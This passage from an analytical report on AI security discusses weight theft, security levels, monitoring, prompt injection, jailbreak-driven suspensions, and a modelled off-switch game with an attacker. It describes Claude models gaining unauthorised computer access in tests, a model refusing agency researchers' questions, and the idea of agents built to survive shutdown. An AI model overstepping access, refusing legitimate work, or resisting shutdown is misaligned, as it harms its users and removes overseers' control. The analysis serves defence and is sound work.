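| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
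| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL5, software and hardware may come only from the developer or from extremely reliable suppliers. Security also takes strong priority over availability, so staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair an urgent fault. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

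The scale measures protection against theft and mimicry. It leaves out poisoned training data and most forms of sabotage, so a company could reach a high level while running a subverted model. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were less certain about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as guidance, so a company's place on the scale is a rough judgement.

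*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn the top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It assumes an attacking operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so that developers can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. They know which measures are practical in a working laboratory, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the standard requires.

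### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. She called this "well below what you need" against a country like China, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

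Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, The Straits Times reports. RAND did not respond to Reuters. The objection has some force, because outsiders can't check how a company has set up its servers or whether employees follow the rules. But Gupta reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged, in an August risk report, that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. SL4 is the level meant to stop most state operations, so by its own account Anthropic was probably below it. The company added that no leading developer had reached the required level. That claim serves Anthropic's interests, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

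Two incidents at Anthropic suggest where security gaps remain. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. In October, researchers at the firm Cathedral, helped by an AI agent, got into Anthropic's internal network in less than half a day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Nobody took model weights in either case, so the incidents are better evidence of how strong the company's outer defences are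 than of how well it protects the weights.

The reviews became public two days after the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A model that can help break encryption is more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The threat also extends to AI developers' own defences, because they use encryption to protect stored weights and the links between their buildings.

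### Protecting the weights

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because the files are very large and few people need to read them directly. In a press release on its study, RAND (2024) listed several priority measures, such as keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. It judged that companies could adopt each measure within a year, but that none was yet widespread.

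A narrow interface is software that lets people use a model's weights but not copy them. Customers of a commercial chatbot use one when they send a question and receive an answer. Inside a laboratory, many employees may have more direct access. SL3 requires authorised staff to use a restricted program too, so a thief with an employee's password can do only what that program allows. RAND found that most uses of a model do not need free access to its weights, but some research does, such as studying how the model works internally. Thiergart and colleagues would put that research in a sealed "weight enclave", where only approved code can run. Researchers would have to wait for testing and approval before trying a new program. A narrow interface does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers.

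Limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights even if an intruder gets past every other defense. If the hardware lets out at most r bytes per second, copying a model of S bytes over the network takes at least S/r seconds. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so a limit of about 44 kilobytes per second would make copying it take about a year. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the same limit allows about 11,000 tokens per second, enough for some 220 people each receiving 50 tokens per second. That could be enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers.

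This may partly explain why RAND's specialists argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues apply the limit only to an internal network that serves no outside customers. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. Anything too large for the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

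Confidential computing keeps a model's weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, sees only encrypted data. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, though it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

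An employee with legitimate access can still help a foreign government. Controls against this include background checks, monitoring, and rules that require two people to approve a sensitive action. Giving fewer people access also greatly reduces the risk. Suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of selling or losing their access. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent, while with 30 people it is 3 percent. If a theft requires access from two of those 30, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent. These figures hold only if the failures are independent, but a state would seek out the most vulnerable people. Some of RAND's specialists wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough at SL5, because companies lack the powers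 that governments use to vet their own staff.

Research ideas are even harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a useful training method may be spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that someone can give it away in a short conversation. Much of what a company knows could therefore leak even if its weights are secure.

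### Limiting what agents can reach and obey

A hijacked AI agent can do only what its permissions allow, so under the principle of least privilege, owners give an agent only the access it needs for its current task. For example, an agent that sorts incoming email can have permission to read and label messages but not to send them. If an attacker hijacks it with a malicious email, they can't use it to write to the owner's colleagues. However, people must predict what access each task requires, and the agent stops when they grant too little.

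After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI applied this principle to its own research. It reduced permanent privileges, removed shared services that an intruder might exploit, and separated risky jobs from the internet so that compromising one program would not be enough to reach it. It also expanded its monitoring of models. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

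This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to cut that work by about a sixth. Monitoring also cannot replace limits on outgoing data. Over an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a hijacked agent could send out a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 19 minutes, possibly before the first alert.

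Prompt injection requires a different defense, which is to separate instructions from data. A language model receives its owner's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens, so it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to follow. Developers train models to give the owner's words priority, which helps but does not always work. A stricter design uses two models. The first receives only the owner's request and plans the steps to take. The second reads the untrusted document and returns the requested information, but has no access to tools. A command hidden in the document might corrupt that information, but it can't directly make the agent send a file. This design makes the agent less flexible, because it fixes its plan in advance and cannot easily change it in response to what it reads.

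The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised system owners to limit the damage a model can do if an injection succeeds. Thiergart and colleagues consider current methods of detecting malicious content inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They propose holding all outside data in a separate area until both software and a person have checked it. That could work for a batch of training data, but an agent that reads hundreds of web pages an hour would lose most of its speed.

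### Deciding who may use a model's hacking skills

Developers also try to keep attackers from using a model through an ordinary account. A provider can verify a customer's identity and employer before allowing sensitive work. Such checks would have hindered the operators of GTG-1002, who only had to claim that they worked for security firms. But a state can register a company or take over a researcher's account. Strict checks also burden students, freelancers and small charities, who may have trouble proving that their work is defensive.

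Misuse classifiers are programs that check requests and answers for signs of an attack. OpenAI combines them with refusals trained into the model and later checks on accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success, though the classifiers might block some attempts and repeated attempts could get the account closed. OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use context from other conversations, which may help against attackers who split an intrusion into harmless-looking tasks.

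Classifiers also stop legitimate work. Suppose 100 out of every million tasks are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 5,000 legitimate tasks, so more than 98 percent of its alerts would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task run through the company's programming interface stops.

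Monitoring can also conflict with customers' privacy. A bank may not want an AI provider to keep its prompts, but the provider may need records to recognise an attack spread over several days. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining customer data.

Developers also limit access to the strongest hacking functions to selected users. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's hacking functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April to give defenders time to prepare. Sceptics told Fortune (2026) that smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos did, and the security firm AISLE published research supporting this. If they are right,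 restricting access delays attackers less than developers suggest, though it still matters for the hardest attacks, where open models have been furthest behind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that attention to a few powerful models can distract from basic protections such as secure sign-in and resistance to deceptive emails. Attackers exploited gaps in these protections in many of the recorded intrusions.

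### What governments advise and require

Government guidance covers many of the same measures. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and agencies from other countries published guidelines for building AI systems securely. In April 2024 the NSA led work on a second guide, this one for organisations that run AI systems. It recommends hardening the interfaces to model weights and storing the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in special security hardware. Both documents are advisory, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring them.

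Some security duties are legally binding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a level of security they must reach. The European duty is broader, but "adequate" is vague enough that people could dispute whether a company at SL3 complies.

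Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Another RAND report sets out several ways to regulate their security. The government could authorise developers that want to sell to federal agencies, but this would not affect other companies. An industry group could certify companies that meet its standard, but it might hesitate to fail its largest members. Companies could also continue to regulate themselves, with more technical help and intelligence from the government. This option is the quickest to introduce, but competition makes it fragile, because a company that slows its research to isolate its network may fall behind one that doesn't.

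Rosen argued that companies also need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. In the United States, CISA is an obvious agency to help pass on such assessments, but job cuts have depleted it, and it has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. In response to the reported breaches of US agencies, Bennie Thompson, the leading Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild it. CISA still issued an alert about ARTEX and similar tools that same week. The cuts may do less damage to alerts like this than to slower work, such as helping a hospital or a water company act on them. The largest AI developers probably depend on CISA less because they can hire their own specialists.

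### Whether defenders should train agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues argued in February 2026 that defenders have to teach AI agents to hack. They reasoned that safeguards on commercial models can't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model, so defenders need agents that find the same weaknesses first. An agent that can only point out suspicious code produces a long list of possible flaws, many of them harmless, but if it can also write an exploit, it can show engineers which flaws are dangerous and need repair first.

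Astra provides some evidence for this. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where the best models tested in July had fully exploited about half the flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the V8 engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws in V8, which OpenAI was disclosing to V8's maintainers. These results came from the restricted version for defenders, so they show the capabilities that skilled defenders could gain and that a thief would get by stealing the model.

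Developing and testing this ability has already caused harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The break-in at Hugging Face also began as a test. Better training may reduce this risk. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But such training offers no protection once someone has stolen a model and retrained it.

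Refusing to train models in attack might slow the spread of the most advanced techniques, but it would not keep the models harmless, because much of the skill comes with general programming ability. The value of training an attack agent depends mainly on whether the developer can keep its weights secure. If it can, it can distribute patches without releasing the agent. If a state steals the weights, it can use the developer's research in its own attacks. A company near SL3 can expect to keep the weights from most criminals but not from a determined state. Zhuo and colleagues' case is therefore strong for agents that modestly improve on what open models can already do, but much weaker for specialist attack agents well beyond that level until their developers have better security.

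### Whether secrecy protects or conceals

Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its security so that attackers can't use the information. RAND's scale partly supports this, since at SL4 a company is supposed to treat details of how it protects its model weights as sensitive. A map of the company's network or the exact behaviour that triggers an alarm would help an intruder. But security specialists have long argued that a defence should still work if an attacker learns its design. Employees who leave take their knowledge of the design with them, and a capable state may learn the details anyway.

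Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to overlook or hide its weaknesses. Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover what the contractors were doing, and although its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity, outsiders still found the way in. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 it adds attacks by an elite external team that can see the system's design and code. By this standard, a company with good security can keep details from the public but must share them with qualified inspectors.

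Arnold (2025), who has written at length against excessive government secrecy, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that requiring companies to disclose their safety plans would not be enough. Publicly admitting that a laboratory is vulnerable to foreign spies does not make it less vulnerable, though it may push customers or lawmakers to demand improvements.

Independent inspectors could settle much of this disagreement. They could examine a developer's systems in confidence, then publish which class of attacker the defences should stop and how the inspectors tested them. An intruder would learn little from this, and the public would no longer have to choose between a company's claims and an assessment made without access to its systems. On the day the reviews became public, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have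 access to developers' internal systems. Anthropic's complaint that RAND lacked such access supports his proposal.

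## The argument that an easily disabled AI system is a liability

Developers have hardened their models mostly against theft and misuse. The argument that owners should also make their AI systems hard to switch off has three premises.

1. Hospitals, armies, power companies and other important users come to depend on AI systems.
2. Adversaries can attack these systems at machine speed, before people have time to respond.
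3. An adversary can use whatever makes a system easy to stop.
4. Owners therefore have reason to make their AI systems hard to stop.

Good evidence shows that attacks can be fast. In some intrusions with ARTEX, attackers gained administrator privileges in under three hours. But none of the documented state operations, including GTG-1002 and Storm-0940, aimed to switch off an AI system. The argument is mostly about what a state might do in a future conflict to users who depend on AI more than they do now.

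### Where the argument comes from

In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being turned off, since it could not then reach its goal. Both men were thinking about a machine that resists its owner, whereas the liability argument concerns an owner who deliberately makes the machine hard to disable.

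In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI agents that take over human roles and gain power. An organisation that restricts its AI systems could fall behind one that does not. This explains why an owner might give up a safeguard that reduces performance, but the argument concerns competition in general and does not depend on an enemy reaching the off switch.

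Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group EFF, treated the risk of hacking as a reason for automated weapons to have an off switch. He warned that hackers could take over such weapons, and that an army might be slow to notice if no soldiers were nearby. Because the weapons share code, an enemy who seized one drone might be able to seize all of them. Recovery could then be difficult or impossible without a physical off switch. The military version of the liability argument starts from the same fear of hacking but reaches the opposite conclusion, and it concerns an enemy who stops the system rather than one who uses it.

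Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?*, which he wrote after officials at the British Foreign Office asked him that question, gives the fullest list of what makes a system hard to stop, with six properties. A system may gain power too quickly for anyone to react (rapidity), or people may not notice its power or harmful aims until too late (imperceptibility). It may also copy itself or grow (expansionism). The other three (robustness, dependence and defence) matter most to an owner who fears an enemy.

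Sourbut uses "robustness" mainly to mean redundancy. Software engineers try to avoid any single part whose failure would bring down the whole system, and they plan for someone unplugging some of the machines. To stop a redundant system, someone has to find and disable every part that keeps it running. Dependence protects a system because people who would lose income or an essential service if it were switched off have a reason to oppose the shutdown, even if the system is dangerous. Defence covers anything that protects a system from attempts to disable it, including weapons, hacking ability, propaganda and legal protection. A system can also hold these in reserve as a deterrent.

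Sourbut intended the list as a warning. He thought the most reliable precaution was to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug, and he expected dependence, emotional as well as economic, to cause trouble first. He also noted that developers have clear commercial reasons to want redundancy and dependence, but more mixed reasons to want defence. The liability argument would strengthen their reasons for wanting defence.

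### Taking the switch or cutting the power

A user can lose an AI system against their will in four ways. An attacker can take control of the stop command, cut off the system's power, network or computing resources, or provoke the owner into shutting it down for safety. A vendor can also withdraw the system, whether or not an attacker is involved.

An attacker who seizes the stop command can send the same instruction as the owner. An intruder with the kind of privileged access that Storm-0940 gained could probably do this. The liability argument fits this case best, because removing the command would prevent the attack. However, an administrator's account usually gives an intruder other ways to cause an outage, such as deleting files or changing passwords. Removing the stop command might only push the intruder towards methods that cause damage that takes longer to repair.

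An attacker can disable an AI system without a stop command by cutting its power. Sandworm's 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid would have cut power to any AI system that depended on it, including one that ignored every order to stop. Redundancy protects against this, but it makes a system somewhat harder for its owner to stop. Suppose a service runs at three sites, any one of which can keep it going, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, the attacker disables all three about once in 8,000 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a single site. If the owner's stop command works 99 percent of the time at each site, the chance that at least one site keeps running after a shutdown order rises from 1 percent with one site to about 3 percent with three.

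The owner in this example has accepted more failed stops (shutdowns the owner ordered that did not happen) in exchange for fewer false stops (shutdowns the rightful owner did not want). This looks like a good trade for a hospital's scheduling system, but an extra two percentage points of failed stops might be too many for a system that could do serious damage in a few minutes. The owner did not have to remove the stop command in either case.

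### Provoking the owner's safety stop

An attacker can also give a system's owner a reason to shut it down. ConnectWise, for example, turned off its own backup service after the Storm-0940 break-in. OpenAI has a rule that staff should pause work when they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The rule is a sensible precaution, but an intruder who could set off such alerts might use it to interrupt the company's research. TeamPCP tried something similar on a small scale by filling its malware with text meant to make AI security scanners refuse to continue.

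The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how little it can take to cause a large-scale shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around its safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release.

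Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Nothing in the statement suggests that a hostile state was involved.

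Anthropic considered the finding far too minor to justify a recall. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter contained no technical case to weigh against its tests. But the episode is relevant whether or not the government was right about the jailbreak, because the people who triggered the stop didn't have to break into Anthropic's systems.

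A hostile state could try the same thing deliberately. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If governments or developers suspend a model whenever someone finds a narrow one, an adversary only has to keep looking until it finds one and report it, perhaps through a researcher with no visible link to the state. Anthropic warned that this standard would essentially halt the release of new leading models across the industry.

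Such reports can also make a model less useful after it returns to service. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An adversary who reported many minor jailbreaks might therefore degrade a service without causing an outage.

Making Fable 5 harder to switch off would be a poor way to address this liability. Anthropic instead began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed ratings would be based on how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on added capability. With such a scale, an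 adversary would need to find a serious jailbreak to force a shutdown, and the owner might well want to shut the system down in that case.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working during the outage, so many customers could switch to a somewhat weaker model. Users who keep a substitute ready are less exposed to a false stop than the liability argument assumes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so there is little precedent for how the government would treat the next report.

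### When the vendor can withdraw

The suspension also meant that Fable 5's customers lost a product they relied on because its vendor withdrew it. The US military has argued that it cannot accept this risk. Anthropic's usage policies do not allow Claude to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon objected to these limits. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded in late February and early March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

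The Pentagon told the court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company felt the military was crossing its "red lines", according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Anthropic replied in April that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can neither see what the model does nor shut it down, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It therefore seems that Anthropic could not have disabled Claude during a war, which had been the most alarming part of the government's case.

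The courts have disagreed about whether a risk remains without hostile intent. In August the California court struck down one designation under a law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and called the government's record "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second designation rests on a broader law, which covers interference by "any person" and does not require hostile intent.

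The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, although Anthropic later resolved such problems. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

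A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone intervening, so a customer cannot prevent the refusal by guarding the controls or running the model on an isolated network. The available protections are to test the model on realistic tasks before relying on it and to keep another model ready. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test before deployment.

Critics of Anthropic want the government to have more control over shutting down military AI systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, argues that the government must be able to stop such a system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and carry on if the vendor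 leaves. An army could meet much of this demand by running its own copy with its own stop command. One drawback is that the vendor may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and if it has no way to stop the army's copy, it can only send a warning.

So far, the known interruption in this dispute came from the customer, when the government told its agencies to stop using Claude.

### The off-switch game

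Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of when a machine should let a person switch it off. In the model, a robot can take an action worth u to a human. Its objective is to maximize value to the human, but u is unknown to it. The robot can act at once, which yields u; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

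Suppose the human knows u and decides rationally, letting the robot act when u is positive and stopping it when u is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(u, 0)], the average value after replacing every negative outcome with 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once, E[u], or of switching itself off, 0. If the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

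If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −20 with probability 0.02, acting at once is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 on average. Waiting is worth 9.8 because the human prevents the bad outcome. The off switch therefore adds 0.4, the expected harm it removes.

This result depends on the human pressing the switch for good reasons. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the toddler cannot judge whether anything is wrong. If a person presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing about u from the press. The paper proves that waiting for the person's decision is then never better than the robot's best choice on its own, and is usually worse.

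For the more realistic case of a human who makes some mistakes, the paper assumes that the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(u) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(u) is how quickly that probability rises as u rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is uncertain and the human responds well to the facts. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's interventions were random. A robot that is very sure of itself, or has a very unreliable human, does better by ignoring the switch.

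### Adding an attacker

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not include an attacker. The following extension is not in their paper or taken from any other source. Let q be the probability that an attacker controls the switch and always presses it, which gives a value of 0. Otherwise the owner controls the switch and uses it correctly. The system with a switch is worth

(1 − q) E[max(u, 0)],

and without a switch it is worth E[u]. If E[u] is positive, the switch pays as long as q is below the expected harm divided by the expected benefit, where the harm counts only the bad outcomes and the benefit only the good ones. In the example this is 0.4 / 9.8, or about 4 percent. The table keeps the same probabilities and changes only how bad the bad outcome is.

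| Value of the bad outcome | Average value without a switch | The switch pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 9.4 | 4% |
| −100 | 7.8 | 20% |
| −400 | 1.8 | 82% |
| −2000 | −30.2 | 100% |

The liability argument can therefore be right about a system whose worst mistakes do little harm. An owner who expects an attacker to control the switch 10 percent of the time should do without one if the bad outcome is −20, but keep it if the bad outcome is −100. At −2000, the system is worth running only if it has a switch, though even an unreliable one is enough.

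The calculation overstates the value of the switch in two ways. It assumes that the owner always notices a bad outcome in time. If the owner catches only half of them, the 4 percent threshold falls to about 2 percent. It also assumes that a false stop does no harm beyond the lost benefit, whereas an attacker would probably wait until the system was most needed. If a badly timed stop causes an extra loss of 90, the threshold falls to 0.4 percent. The liability argument is therefore stronger when the owner depends more on the system. If the bad outcome is instead −2000 and the extra loss is the same, the owner should still never run the system without a switch, and should run it with one only if q is below about 10 percent.

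The calculation also leaves out Eckersley's concern that an enemy who gets into an AI system may prefer using it to disabling it. If an enemy has a 1 percent chance of taking over the system and doing 2,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 20 units, about twice the system's expected benefit. This favours keeping an off switch, because one that the enemy cannot disable could prevent much of that harm.

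Most importantly, q is not fixed, so an owner who finds the switch too risky can secure it instead of removing it. If a bad outcome is worth −20, a switch that an attacker controls 5 percent of the time makes the system worth 9.31, slightly less than the 9.4 it is worth without a switch. If better protection cuts q to 1 percent, the system with the switch is worth 9.70.

### Easy for the owner and easy for the enemy

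How easy an AI system is to stop depends on who is trying to stop it. A technician in a guarded building may be able to cut the power to a room of computers by hand in a few seconds, but a hacker in another country cannot do this, however good their software is. The liability argument depends on the premise that an adversary can use whatever makes a system easy to stop. That premise is not true in general, and without it the conclusion does not follow.

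An AI system can be easy for its owner to stop but hard for an enemy to stop if stopping it requires something that the owner has and the enemy lacks, such as physical presence, a secret key or the agreement of several trusted people. Building these controls is an engineering problem, and some of them make stopping the system slower, but they still leave the owner much better placed than the enemy to stop it.

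It is sometimes hard to let the owner disable an AI system without also letting an enemy do so. An enemy who has recruited one of the owner's employees, or stolen everything that proves the owner's identity, can do whatever the owner can. An enemy can also provoke a safety stop by supplying evidence that leads the owner to shut the system down. This is difficult to guard against, and stronger access controls do not help, because the person shutting the system down really is the owner. The owner needs a better way to judge the evidence, and sometimes has to decide before the facts are clear.

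Fast-acting AI agents make this problem worse. If an agent can do serious damage within a minute, its owner may need a way to stop it immediately, without anyone else's approval. An enemy who gains access to that control can stop the agent just as easily. When the owner has an hour to act, there is time to check who is asking for the shutdown and why.

When a drone is out of reach, its owner can stop it only by radio, and an enemy may be able to jam the signal. If the drone shuts down whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming. If it carries on, the enemy can prevent the owner from stopping it. A secret key does not solve this, because a loss of contact looks the same whoever caused it. The owner has to choose in advance between more false stops and more failed stops. The liability argument is most persuasive for systems like this, which work far from their owners and face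 an enemy who can interfere with their communications.

Even where the argument holds, it supports only a narrow conclusion. A drone could return to base when it loses contact and still obey an authentic order to stop. To block false stop orders, its owner would accept that some authentic ones fail, which is very different from building a drone that nobody can stop.

### Whether rivals without shutdown controls would win

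Someone could accept all this and still argue that competition forces owners to remove off switches from their AI systems. If one army removes them and another keeps them, the first might keep fighting while the second deals with false stops.

With the numbers above, this advantage often seems small. If q is 1 percent and a bad outcome is −20, a rival that removes its switches saves about 0.1 per round in false stops but loses 0.4 to accidents, so it does worse on average. If q is 10 percent, the same rival saves almost 1 per round and does better. The competitive argument therefore depends on attackers being able to seize switches fairly often and on owners being unable to do much about it.

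Averages can be misleading in a race, however. A rival without switches has a 2 percent chance of a bad outcome in each round, so about half of such rivals would get through 34 rounds without a bad outcome. Until a rival had one, it would look slightly better than a careful competitor, whose managers or generals might copy it. Competition could therefore spread a bad practice long before its harm became obvious. This is the most plausible way for Hendrycks's concern about competitive pressure to apply to shutdown.

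Whether the switch is worth keeping also depends on who pays for accidents. A company might lose 20 when its system goes wrong while the public loses 2,000. The switch is then worth keeping for the company only while q is below 4 percent, but for everyone together it is worth keeping at any q below 100 percent. An owner could therefore rationally remove a switch that society needs, and appeals to the owner's self-interest would not prevent it. Rules that make owners pay for the damage would bring the two thresholds closer together.

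A rival without shutdown controls would also have a weakness its enemies could exploit. Decoy tests by Pasquini and colleagues showed that an enemy may be able to take over a hacking agent and turn it against others. If a state found that one of its agents had been captured and was attacking the state's own network, it would want to stop the agent immediately. Its enemy would have a strong reason to capture such agents and leave them running.

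The limited evidence of what states do also counts against the idea that they win by removing controls. The operators of GTG-1002 kept human approval for the main decisions, which took a few minutes each time. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon objected to a vendor's power over a military system, and the Pentagon's supporters asked for the government to have the power to stop the system. These cases are weak evidence of how states would act in a long war in which both sides attack each other's AI every day. Under that pressure, a state might start building agents designed to survive attempts to disable them, and its rivals would have to decide whether to do the same.

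## Shutdown controls that the owner can use and an attacker cannot

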